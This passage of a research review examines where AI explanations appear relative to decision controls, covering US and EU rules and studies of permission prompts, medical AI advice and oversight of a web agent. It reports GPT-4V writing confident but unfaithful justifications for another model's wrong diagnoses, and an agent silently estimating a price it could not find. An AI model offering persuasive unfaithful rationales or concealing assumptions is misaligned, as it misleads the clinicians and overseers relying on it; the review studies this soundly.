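One of the letter's examples shows how such a card could help a hospital committee. Hospitals and insurers across the country chose patients for programmes of extra care using an algorithm that treated past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. A 2019 study in *Science* found that the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, because they tended to have less access to care and therefore lower costs. A committee that read on a model card that the tool predicted costs might have asked about this before buying it, whereas a doctor looking at one patient's score would have been much less likely to notice the problem.

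The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) accepted much of what ONC had claimed about clinicians. Its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) described transparency as mainly supporting evaluation by health systems, "rather than point-of-care decision-making by individual clinicians". But AMIA objected that removing the requirement was premature, because one year was too short to judge it, developers had already paid to meet it, and ONC had not explained how it searched for evidence of use. If ONC had no evaluation method, AMIA argued, it was hard to tell whether the requirement had failed or nobody had measured it properly.

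AMIA also reported that its physician members would not trust an AI tool unless they could at least assess how its developers had trained it, even if they did not always look. So a card that nobody opens may still have an effect. If a link reassures a doctor who never follows it, she may be more willing to accept wrong doses as well as right ones. In an American Medical Association survey that AMIA cites, 78% of physicians rated clear explanations of how AI decisions are made as useful. This is evidence that physicians want explanations, but it does not show how often they would read them.

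ONC adopted the change anyway. It released the final rule on 26 October 2026, and GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 December 2026 as the effective date for most of it. The HTI-1 requirement therefore remains in force until then. ONC removed only 14 of the 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had proposed, but it still removed the model card requirement. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments had opposed this. ONC's final reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal rules against discrimination. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed ONC's adoption of several of the association's recommendations. From 28 December, hospitals that want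 a model card will have to ask for one in their contracts.

### What the FDA expects a doctor to be able to review

The FDA comes closer than ONC did to asking for a reason about the individual patient. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions for the exemption is that the software lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

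The agency explained how developers can meet this condition in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it recommended a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the data it needs, how its algorithm works and how the developers validated it. Developers could put this account in the software or in its labelling, which includes manuals, so it didn't have to appear near the accept button. But the agency also recommended that the software's output give the professional relevant information about the patient and alert her to problems such as missing or corrupted data. In the vancomycin case, the output might show the kidney results behind the new dose and flag that today's result had not arrived.

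Software has to meet these conditions only to qualify for an exemption. A developer who prefers to keep the basis hidden can go through device review instead. The 2022 guidance also tended to treat software that gives one specific recommendation as a device, partly because people may defer too readily to a single answer. In 2026 the FDA relaxed this for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. AMIA argued that the FDA's narrower oversight made ONC's transparency requirements more important.

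Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review, and concludes that only the nondiscrimination rule will now apply to them. This may be slightly too pessimistic, because a tool that the Cures Act exempts from device review must still let the professional review the basis of its recommendations, even after HTI-5 takes effect.

### A right to override, with the reasons in the instructions

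The European Union's AI Act separates explanations from override controls more sharply. It imposes duties on the makers of *high-risk* systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring software and the AI in many medical devices.

Under Article 13, the maker must supply instructions for use to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. In the dosing example, this is the hospital, not the doctor. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and the information the deployer needs to interpret its output. The system must also be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but the article doesn't specify where an explanation should appear.

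Under Article 14, the system must enable the person overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interpret its output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. She must also be able to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, and to remain aware of her tendency to over-rely on it, a risk the article calls *automation bias*.

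A designer could reasonably meet part of Article 14 by putting a rationale beside the override button, since the article mentions interface tools as a means of oversight. But a hospital might also comply with a clear manual, a training session and an override button, in which case a doctor could reject a wrong dose but would have nothing on the screen to help her recognise it.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, in December 2026 neither article binds the maker of a dosing system that counts as a medical device.

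### How close each rule brings the explanation

| Rule | Information or control | Required placement |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Label identifying an advertisement | On the screen with the advertisement |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Why the user received it | Reachable from the advertisement |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main criteria for recommendations | Must exist, in the terms and conditions |
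| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Switch between ranking options | Reachable from the feed |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Model card | Reachable, by a link if the developer prefers |
| HTI-5, from 28 December 2026 | Model card | No requirement |
| FDA guidance | Purpose, logic and validation | Reachable, in the software or its labelling |
| FDA guidance | Patient's data and any gaps in it | In the software's output |
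| AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy and risks | Must exist, in the instructions for use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to override or stop | Control must exist, with no set position |

None of these rules requires a rationale for the particular recommendation to appear beside the accept and override controls. The FDA's recommendation about patient data comes nearest, but a developer could follow it and still put the data on a results page and the buttons on an order page. The rules cover the other two lines on the dose screen even less. The accuracy figure in the AI Act's instructions describes the system as a whole, not the particular dose the doctor is considering. No rule in the table requires or recommends a forecast of the patient's drug level on the new dose and the old one.

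## Does showing the reason at the moment of choice change the choice?

Some phone apps give a reason just before a person decides, which none of these rules requires. When an Android app requests access to the camera or contact list, the phone displays a prompt with buttons to allow or deny it. The app's developer can add a rationale, for example that the app needs the camera to scan documents. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) found in *Explanation Beats Context* that only 16% of 2,569 permission requests in popular apps had a rationale, and about half of those rationales contained little more than a statement that the app needed the permission. Since the choice is real and the rationale is optional, researchers can compare what people choose with and without one.

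### At launch or in context

Elbitar and colleagues built four mock versions of each of 30 apps. The versions asked for permission either at launch or in context (when the user reached the feature that needed it), with or without a rationale. The rationale stated the purpose of the request in a separate dialog before the phone's prompt. Each of 473 online workers used four apps, one in each version, with a goal such as starting a conference call. They then said in a survey whether they would grant the permission, and rated their decision.

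Giving a rationale multiplied the odds of granting a request (grants per denial) by 2.73, and asking in context multiplied them by 1.48. The table converts these odds into percentages. Its other rows show how much ratings on a seven-point scale differed from those for a request made at launch without a rationale.

| | Launch, no rationale | Launch, rationale | In context, no rationale | In context, rationale |
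|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would grant | 74% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| Felt informed | baseline | +0.66 | +0.30 | +0.59 |
| Found the purpose clear | baseline | +0.93 | +0.36 | +0.92 |
| Felt satisfied with the decision | baseline | +0.18 | +0.08 (not significant) | +0.06 |

Neither the rationale nor the timing significantly changed how much control people felt they had over the decision.

A rationale made people feel 0.66 points more informed at launch but only 0.29 points more in context, probably because someone who has just tapped "scan document" can guess why the app needs the camera. The rationale also improved clarity and satisfaction more at launch than in context. It multiplied the odds that people granted permission by about the same factor at either time.

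People seem to learn most from a reason when the rest of the screen has not already made it obvious. For example, a doctor who opened a patient's record to check something else may learn much more from a line about kidneys beside the accept button than a colleague who has just watched the patient's kidney results fall.

The experiment doesn't directly test co-location, though, because it varied when people made the decision and not how far the rationale was from it. Both versions with a rationale put it immediately before the decision, and no version kept it in a menu.

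It is also hard to say whether the extra grants were good decisions, because permission requests have no objectively correct answer. One person may sensibly refuse to share a location that another is happy to share. The rise from 74% to 89% could mean people understood the request better, or that they gave in to it. The ratings suggest they understood it better, but people can feel informed when they are not. When Elbitar and colleagues asked what the rationale had said, only 49% of the answers were correct, and 45% were unrelated to it. More than a third of the workers also thought the rationale came from the phone's operating system, when it came from the app requesting the data.

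The researchers had checked what each app did before writing its rationale, but real developers are less careful. An earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps found that a significant proportion of the purposes developers stated were wrong. Cao and colleagues cite this analysis in the field study described next.

### Refusals that went missing

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days. Participants installed an app that recorded about 36,000 permission decisions on their own phones. They denied 7.1% of the requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. After the researchers controlled for country, type of permission, privacy attitudes and several other factors, the odds of a denial were still about half as high when a request came with an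 explanation.

Developers had chosen which requests to explain, so the explained requests may have come from more considerate developers or better-known apps. A bigger problem is that the recording app counted only answers to the phone's own prompt. Many explanation dialogs have a "Not now" button, and an app may skip the phone's prompt when someone taps it, so these refusals were missed. Cao and colleagues found 540 of them among the English-language messages, but left them out of the denial rates because only 15% of the apps gave explanations.

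But the 7.1% figure comes from those same apps. It covers 1,804 explained requests, of which about 128 were denied. Adding the 540 missing refusals gives 668 refusals out of 2,344 explained requests, or 28%, nearly twice the rate for unexplained ones. This estimate is rough, and one person may have refused the same message several times. Still, it leaves little support for the claim that explanations halve refusals. When people can decline on the explanation screen itself, those who would have refused the request may leave before they are counted. The experiment with mock apps avoids this problem because every worker answered the same question, whether or not they had seen a rationale. It is therefore better evidence that reasons increase grants.

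The field study is more useful for understanding why people decide as they do. Participants denied 26.9% of the requests they had not expected and 12.2% of those they had expected. Their most common reason for granting a permission was that they wanted a feature that needed it. For almost a quarter of denials, they said the app shouldn't need the permission. A rationale that names the feature addresses both reasons.

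Many people have partly decided before any prompt appears. Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *From Discovery to Decisions*, interviewed 19 American Android users about how they find, choose and start using apps. People who had installed an app because a friend recommended it were often confident enough from the start to override their hesitation at the prompt. This fits the mock-app experiment, in which differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in decisions. A one-sentence explanation beside the buttons is therefore only one of several influences on the choice.

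### Requests without a reason

In the photocopier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, people complied more often when the request included a reason that explained nothing. This suggests that a message may lead people to grant more permissions without helping them understand the request.

Explanations for permission requests on phones often give no specific reason. *The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025) classified 720 sentences that Android apps use to explain these requests. Of these, 58% named a specific feature, 12% gave only a vague purpose, such as "for the app to work correctly", and 30% gave no purpose.

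The team then wrote 320 rationales that differed in tone, perspective, specificity and added assurances, and showed each of 960 people four of them. Naming the feature made people feel very slightly more informed (0.16 points on a seven-point scale) and more satisfied (0.07 points). Some wording changed decisions without adding any information about the permission. People had 29% lower odds of granting a request that began "We would like" than one with the wording "is needed".

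In another of the team's comparisons, people were more likely to grant a request when it was polite, named the feature and promised not to send personal data off the phone than when it vaguely said "for the app to work correctly". The two messages differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness. The promise may have mattered as much as the reason, and users can't check it from the dialog. Since everyone in the experiment saw some rationale, the results also can't show whether a vague one is more persuasive than none.

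*Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues, 2025) compares web pages that show a message about a permission request with pages that don't. The researchers searched about 770,000 pages for messages about access to location, notifications, cameras and microphones. For 2,675 pages, they matched the text with Chrome's records of how often visitors granted, denied, dismissed or ignored the browser's prompt. Pages with a neutral message had a grant rate 8 percentage points higher than pages with none, after adjusting for the type of permission and the other features of the message. Saying what the permission was for added another 4 points to the grant rate and 2 points to the denial rate, and lowered the share of ignored prompts by 4 points, so slightly more people decided to either grant or deny permission.

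The paper reports a much larger rise in grants, 30 points, for messages with a direct request such as "Please allow access to your location". This is probably a misprint. The four outcomes must add up to 100%, and the paper reports that denials fell by 2 points, ignored prompts fell by 1 and dismissals didn't change, so grants could have risen by only about 3 points. If the rise was about 3 points, asking people to click "allow" worked nearly as well as telling them why.

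Layout mattered far more than wording. Overlays that appeared before or alongside the prompt were associated with a grant rate 41 percentage points higher, and full-screen messages with one 33 points higher. An overlay often dims the page and points an arrow at the browser's prompt, leaving visitors little else to do. As on phones, some people may have given up at the website's own message and never reached the browser's prompt. Chrome's figures don't include them.

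On the web, the closest equivalent to putting an explanation beside the controls is showing a message on the page while the browser's permission buttons are visible. Showing them together had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for layout, and the estimate was 9 points in the wrong direction. People granted permission significantly less often, also by 9 points, when the page offered an alternative, such as typing in an address instead of sharing a location. Some people evidently share data only because they see no other way to get what they came for.

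All of these figures are correlations across existing websites. Chrome collected its data almost a year and a half after the team saved the pages, and sites with overlays may differ from others in what they offer. But together with the wording experiment, the figures suggest that much of a message's effect at the moment of choice doesn't depend on the reason it gives. Visitors to sites with dialogs before the prompt also reported more annoyance and found the decision harder.

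People may be just as ready to follow reasons from an adviser that isn't requesting the data. Help Net Security's *AI vs. you* describes an experiment in which people often moved towards an AI model's judgement about a permission after reading its reasoning, and sometimes ended up favouring an unsafe decision.

### Visible, or one tap away

None of the permission studies tested the same reason at different distances from the buttons. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with an experiment on a simulated smartwatch. In it, 44 people watched 30-second videos filmed from the wearer's point of view and imagined being the wearer. After each video, a watch face on the computer screen recommended an action, such as opening a running playlist, and the participant accepted or dismissed it.

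Each participant tried four displays, watching ten videos with each. One display had no explanation. Another always showed a paragraph of text, which participants might have to scroll to finish. A third always showed four short labels with icons, giving the wearer's apparent goal, activity, location and the object in use. The fourth, an adaptive display, showed the same labels automatically only when the system had low confidence in its recommendation. Otherwise, participants had to tap a button to see them.

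| Compared with no explanation | Visible paragraph | Visible labels | Adaptive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to decide | 4.6 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Self-rated understanding (seven-point scale) | +1.11 | +1.03 | +0.83 |
| Recommendations accepted | about the same | +7 points | about the same |

All three kinds of explanation made people feel they understood the AI better, with no significant differences among them, but only the visible labels raised acceptance. People spent longer on the paragraph, but they accepted no more recommendations than they did without an explanation. The paragraph was just as visible as the labels, so visibility alone was not enough to change the choice.

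The comparison between visible and adaptive labels is relevant to placement because, for high-confidence recommendations, the content was identical and the only difference was whether people had to tap to see it. Across all the videos, people accepted 5.8 percentage points more recommendations when the labels were always visible. The two displays looked the same for the low-confidence half of the recommendations, so if the whole difference arose in the other half, it would be almost 12 points there. But participants might also have noticed that the adaptive labels appeared by themselves when the system was unsure, and treated this as a warning. A single acceptance rate for each display isn't enough to separate these explanations.

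That rate also doesn't distinguish recommendations that suited the situation from those that didn't. Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels worked partly because people had less time to overthink, and they warn that the extra trust may have been superficial. In interviews, 30 of the 44 participants complained about the extra effort of the adaptive display, but 28 said they wanted more control over how much explanation they saw, and it would be hard to satisfy both groups with one design.

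Another experiment found no clear effect of when the reason appeared. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to judge a language model's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. One group saw the model's rationale with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and the third saw it only if they pressed a button. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, and the differences were not significant.

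This is weak evidence that placement doesn't matter. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, and they accepted nearly everything. Many of them would have known where Miami is, so they had little need for the rationale. Its content did affect acceptance, which was 94% with a sound rationale and 86% with a flawed one. In the Miami example, the flawed rationale put the city in California, but the answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, was still right. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that mistake made a worse decision because they had read the explanation.

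### Information that clinicians have to look for

In these experiments, participants knew the explanation was there and could reach it with at most one tap. Hospital staff often need many more steps to reach an explanation. One study of access logs suggests they may rarely take those steps, although it concerns test results, not explanations of a recommendation.

Nestor, Fedotov and colleagues (2021), in *An electronic health record (EHR) log analysis shows limited clinician engagement*, examined whether clinicians viewed the genetic test results of 1,071 patients at a New York medical centre. The patients had joined a research programme, which stored their results as PDFs in a separate "Genetics" section of the health record. Over about 14 months, 30 clinicians entered that section for 31 of the patients, and 13 of these clinicians opened documents, viewing results for 13 patients in total,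 about 1% of the group.

That figure makes the neglect look slightly worse than it was. The test had found nothing that called for action in 1,021 of the patients, so a doctor lost little by not reading their reports. Clinicians opened five of the 50 positive results, and in two of those five cases the finding informed the patient's care. An opening rate of 10% is still low for results that the programme had selected because doctors could act on them.

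The access-cost model would predict something like this, but the logs can't be used to test it because no comparison group had the results on the main screen. The clinicians had not ordered the tests and may not have known that the results existed, and some of the patients may not have had an appointment during the study. Something besides distance also kept clinicians from the files, because 17 of the 30 reached the Genetics section and left without opening one. Some groups, mostly of trainees, spent only a few seconds there on average and may have been passing through. The groups of mostly senior physicians who usually opened the files spent an average of 93 or 151 seconds on them, depending on the group. That is a long time in a working day, which suggests that these doctors found the results worth reading once they had a reason to look.

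### Skimming what is already on the screen

When an explanation is on the main screen, people don't have to look for it, but they can still skip it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They were studying trust and had assumed participants would read every explanation.

The 283 people in the analysis predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, family background and tuition debts. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. One group saw no explanation. The others could see, without clicking, which facts had counted most towards the suggestion, shown as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or text.

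In the later part of the study, the researchers tested participants by hiding an instruction in one of the explanations to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

The test was harsher than it sounds, because participants had little to gain from reading further. It came with the easiest student in the set, and every participant had already chosen the right answer, which the AI agreed with. But the timings for the whole study show the same habit. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation combined. They spent about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed.

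This is a reasonable way to save effort, and the people who decided fastest were no less accurate. But it means people will pay the least attention to an explanation beside the accept button when they and the system make the same mistake. If the doctor already believes the lower vancomycin dose is right, she may not notice that the rationale cites another patient's kidney result.

The explanations may still have influenced people who barely read them. When the AI's answer differed from their first choice, participants switched to it 43% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlights had no significant effect, although they contained the same information and were closest to the data. These multiples are very uncertain. The researchers collected the data on texts and bar charts in a later round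 with a different AI model, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

Participants had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, since they switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Text explanations seem to have removed most of that ability in people with no previous experience of AI, who switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one. The AI was right 73% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

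## Does a rationale beside the advice help people reject bad advice?

In the dropout experiment, text explanations swayed inexperienced people whether the suggestion was right or wrong, but the task required no expertise. A doctor who reads that her patient's kidney function has fallen knows what the claim means and where to check it, so a rationale might help her reject a wrong dose even if it would merely persuade a lay person.

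### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of reader. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. An AI model also gave an answer for each photograph, and it was right about ten and wrong about two.

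Each person saw one of four displays. The plainest gave the AI's answer and its confidence. The second added a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, and the third added similar photographs with the same diagnosis. The fourth added a few written reasons from the language model GPT-4V. The researchers told GPT-4V what the diagnostic model had concluded, right or wrong, and instructed it to explain why.

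The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy rose or fell with each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. In every row, the fall when the AI was wrong is 1.6 to 1.7 times the rise when it was right, so the richer displays seem to have made people follow the AI more often without making them better at judging when to follow it.

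Written reasons did better overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people had responded the same way to a less accurate model, written reasons would have done worse than the plain answer if the model was right less than about 58% of the time. The overall differences between the displays were not statistically significant. The extra harm that written reasons did when the AI was wrong was barely significant (p = 0.035).

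One of the misleading explanations shows why checking didn't protect people. The AI had called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported that diagnosis by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and participants had just read about it in a tutorial. Someone who compared the sentence with the photograph could easily agree with it and accept the wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented a sign outright, but often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present.

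The quality of the reasons mattered little. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, people benefited more from written reasons than from heat maps or similar photographs, and this advantage was clearest among explanations the dermatologists had rated poor.

### Did the doctors resist?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and its help raised that share by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the four displays.

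In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu attributes this to how people use an explanation. An expert can compare it with what she already knows, but someone with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Physicians who were right 11.5% of the time could lose at most about 12 points of accuracy, while the lay people started at about 70%. The lay people also had only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer was right. A physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis still had to find the right one among hundreds of skin diseases, and if she failed, she scored the same as a colleague who had believed the AI.

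Xu and colleagues partly address the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. But this measure has the same weakness, because it counts a student as deferential even if she rejected every wrong diagnosis from the AI and replaced each with another wrong one.

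Physicians gained the most from the plain answer (25.8 points) and the least from written reasons (17.7 points), but this difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.27). Zewe nevertheless reports, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians performed best without an explanation.

The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's answer from the start, as the doctor does on the dose screen. Among physicians who saw written reasons, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is three or four people. After both rounds of decisions, accuracy was about the same in either order.

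### Radiologists reading step-by-step reasoning

A study of specialists seems to contradict these results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

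The first format was a standard answer of about 63 words, with little or no explanation. The second was a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third was a step-by-step explanation that ended in a single diagnosis. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, 7.2 points more than those given the standard answer, and 9.7 points more than those given the list.

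Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's errors, but this conflicts with their data on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. The ranges in the table cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4.

| Radiologists who gave the AI's diagnosis | Standard answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
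| When it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard answer. The advantage of the reasoning was that they accepted correct diagnoses more often. They accepted these 94% of the time even when the explanation contained mistakes, which suggests that they were not judging the advice by its steps.

The formats also differed in how often their advice was correct. The step-by-step diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases, the standard answer in 15, and the first diagnosis on the list in 13. One more correct case can raise accuracy by up to five percentage points, a large part of the step-by-step format's 7.2-point lead over the standard answer. The lead remained after a statistical adjustment for the correctness of the advice. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats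 were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

The list of five is the clearest warning for designers, because radiologists gave the wrong first diagnosis at least twice as often with it as with the other formats. They did so even though the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. A list should have encouraged them to think again, since doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so people stop thinking of others. The list was also wrong in more cases than the other formats, and the wrong diagnosis may have been especially tempting in some of those cases.

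### Why the results differ

| | Lay people (Xu and colleagues) | Physicians (Xu and colleagues) | Radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between two diagnoses | Name a skin disease | Name a disease from scans and notes |
| Material | Photograph | Photograph | Scans and a description of the patient |
| AI right | 83% | About 79% | 65–80%, depending on the format |
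| Origin of the written reasons | GPT-4V, told the diagnosis | GPT-4V, told the diagnosis | GPT-4, which also made the diagnosis |
| Wrong advice with written reasons, compared with a plain answer | Did more harm | No clear difference | Equally common with steps, far more common with a list |

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience and were working in their own field, so they could often recognise a bad diagnosis regardless of any explanation shown with it. The physicians averaged six years in practice and were looking at unfamiliar skin diseases.

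They also had more evidence to check the explanation against. A radiologist who reads that a patient has masses in the liver can look for them on the scan and in the notes. The people in the skin study had only a photograph, without the patient's age or history, so they had little that could contradict the explanation.

The explanations were produced in different ways. GPT-4 wrote out its steps and its diagnosis together, so a faulty step could in principle appear in the text. In the skin study, GPT-4V wrote a justification for another model's diagnosis and was instructed to list only signs it was certain of. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have made it sound confident. GPT-4V had no access to what had driven the other model's diagnosis, so its explanation could have been faithful only by luck. Many products could have the same problem, since it is easy to attach a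 language model to an existing system and ask it to explain the output. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that step-by-step explanations can also misrepresent how a model reached its decision.

But the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In neither did written reasons make people reject wrong advice more often than a plain answer did. The studies differed in how much the reasons increased acceptance, and in whether the additional acceptances were mostly of good advice.

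Other medical studies rarely show whether explanations help people reject bad advice. The 2026 literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations had a positive effect on decisions in 23 of the 34 studies that measured this. Only six studies measured safety, and two of those found a negative effect.

### Putting the evidence on the same screen

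If readers need something to check a rationale against, designers could also provide the source material. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence*. Earlier work, including a 2021 study they cite by Bansal and colleagues, had found that explanations can increase overreliance.

Each of 208 online workers assessed eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model labeled each claim true or false and gave a level of certainty. The workers then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

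One group saw an explanation of the verdict. For the windmill claim, which the AI judged false, the explanation quoted a source document as stating that a good site could repay the energy "in three years or less". A second group saw an explanation of the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw no explanation. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen with one click each.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
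|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

How often people used the verdict did not differ significantly, so the explanations neither helped people reject wrong verdicts nor misled them. Some participants understandably found the explanations of certainty contradictory and confusing. The one for the windmill claim, for example, matched "expended to" in a document with "invested in building" in the claim and counted this match as a reason for doubt.

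People who were given an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, apparently because the explanation often told them enough. This did no visible harm in the experiment, where the researchers had edited the explanations for consistency and the documents were short. But if people relied on a persuasive summary of a long document in the same way, they could miss errors.

Almost two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources. Clicking within the screen takes less effort than visiting another website, but the higher rate of checking may have other causes. An AI that is wrong half the time gives people a good reason to check, as the access-cost model predicts. The researchers had also told participants that the documents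 were reasonably reliable.

Since every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. The pilot sessions hint at an effect. People there had to decide whether the claims were true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI altogether. Partly to stop this, the researchers changed the question to one about using the AI's verdict. But ignoring the AI may have been a sensible way to get the right answer.

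The option to do more research also made rejection easy, because people could turn down a verdict without knowing the correct one. A doctor who can only "accept" or "override" a recommended dose has to supply a better one herself if she overrides it. She might reject more wrong doses if a third button let her send the question to a pharmacist.

### Checking the work of an agent

A rationale for one dose can fit in a sentence, but an AI agent's answer after ten minutes of searching websites depends on dozens of steps, any of which could be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows a running record of its actions with screenshots.

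In the first study, people used this record as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the people affected noticed. The estimate was in the record, along with everything else the agent had done.

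The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A *flowchart* showed the main steps in order. A *citation* summary explained the answer in prose, with links to the relevant screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met each one, and what it had assumed, for example that the family wasn't bringing guests.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
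|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Recognised right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Each summary was paired with different tasks, so some of the gap may come from how hard the errors were to find. The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked logical or matched what they would have done. A flowchart can encourage this mistake because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

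For the third study, the team combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement took people to the relevant screenshot and highlighted the evidence. Each of the 12 participants checked four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
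| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With so few people, none of these effects is certain. The interval for the effect on time includes zero, and the interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes it.

The small gain in accuracy came from accepting more right answers. Participants rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. So the new display may have reduced underreliance slightly, but it left overreliance at 46% and made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

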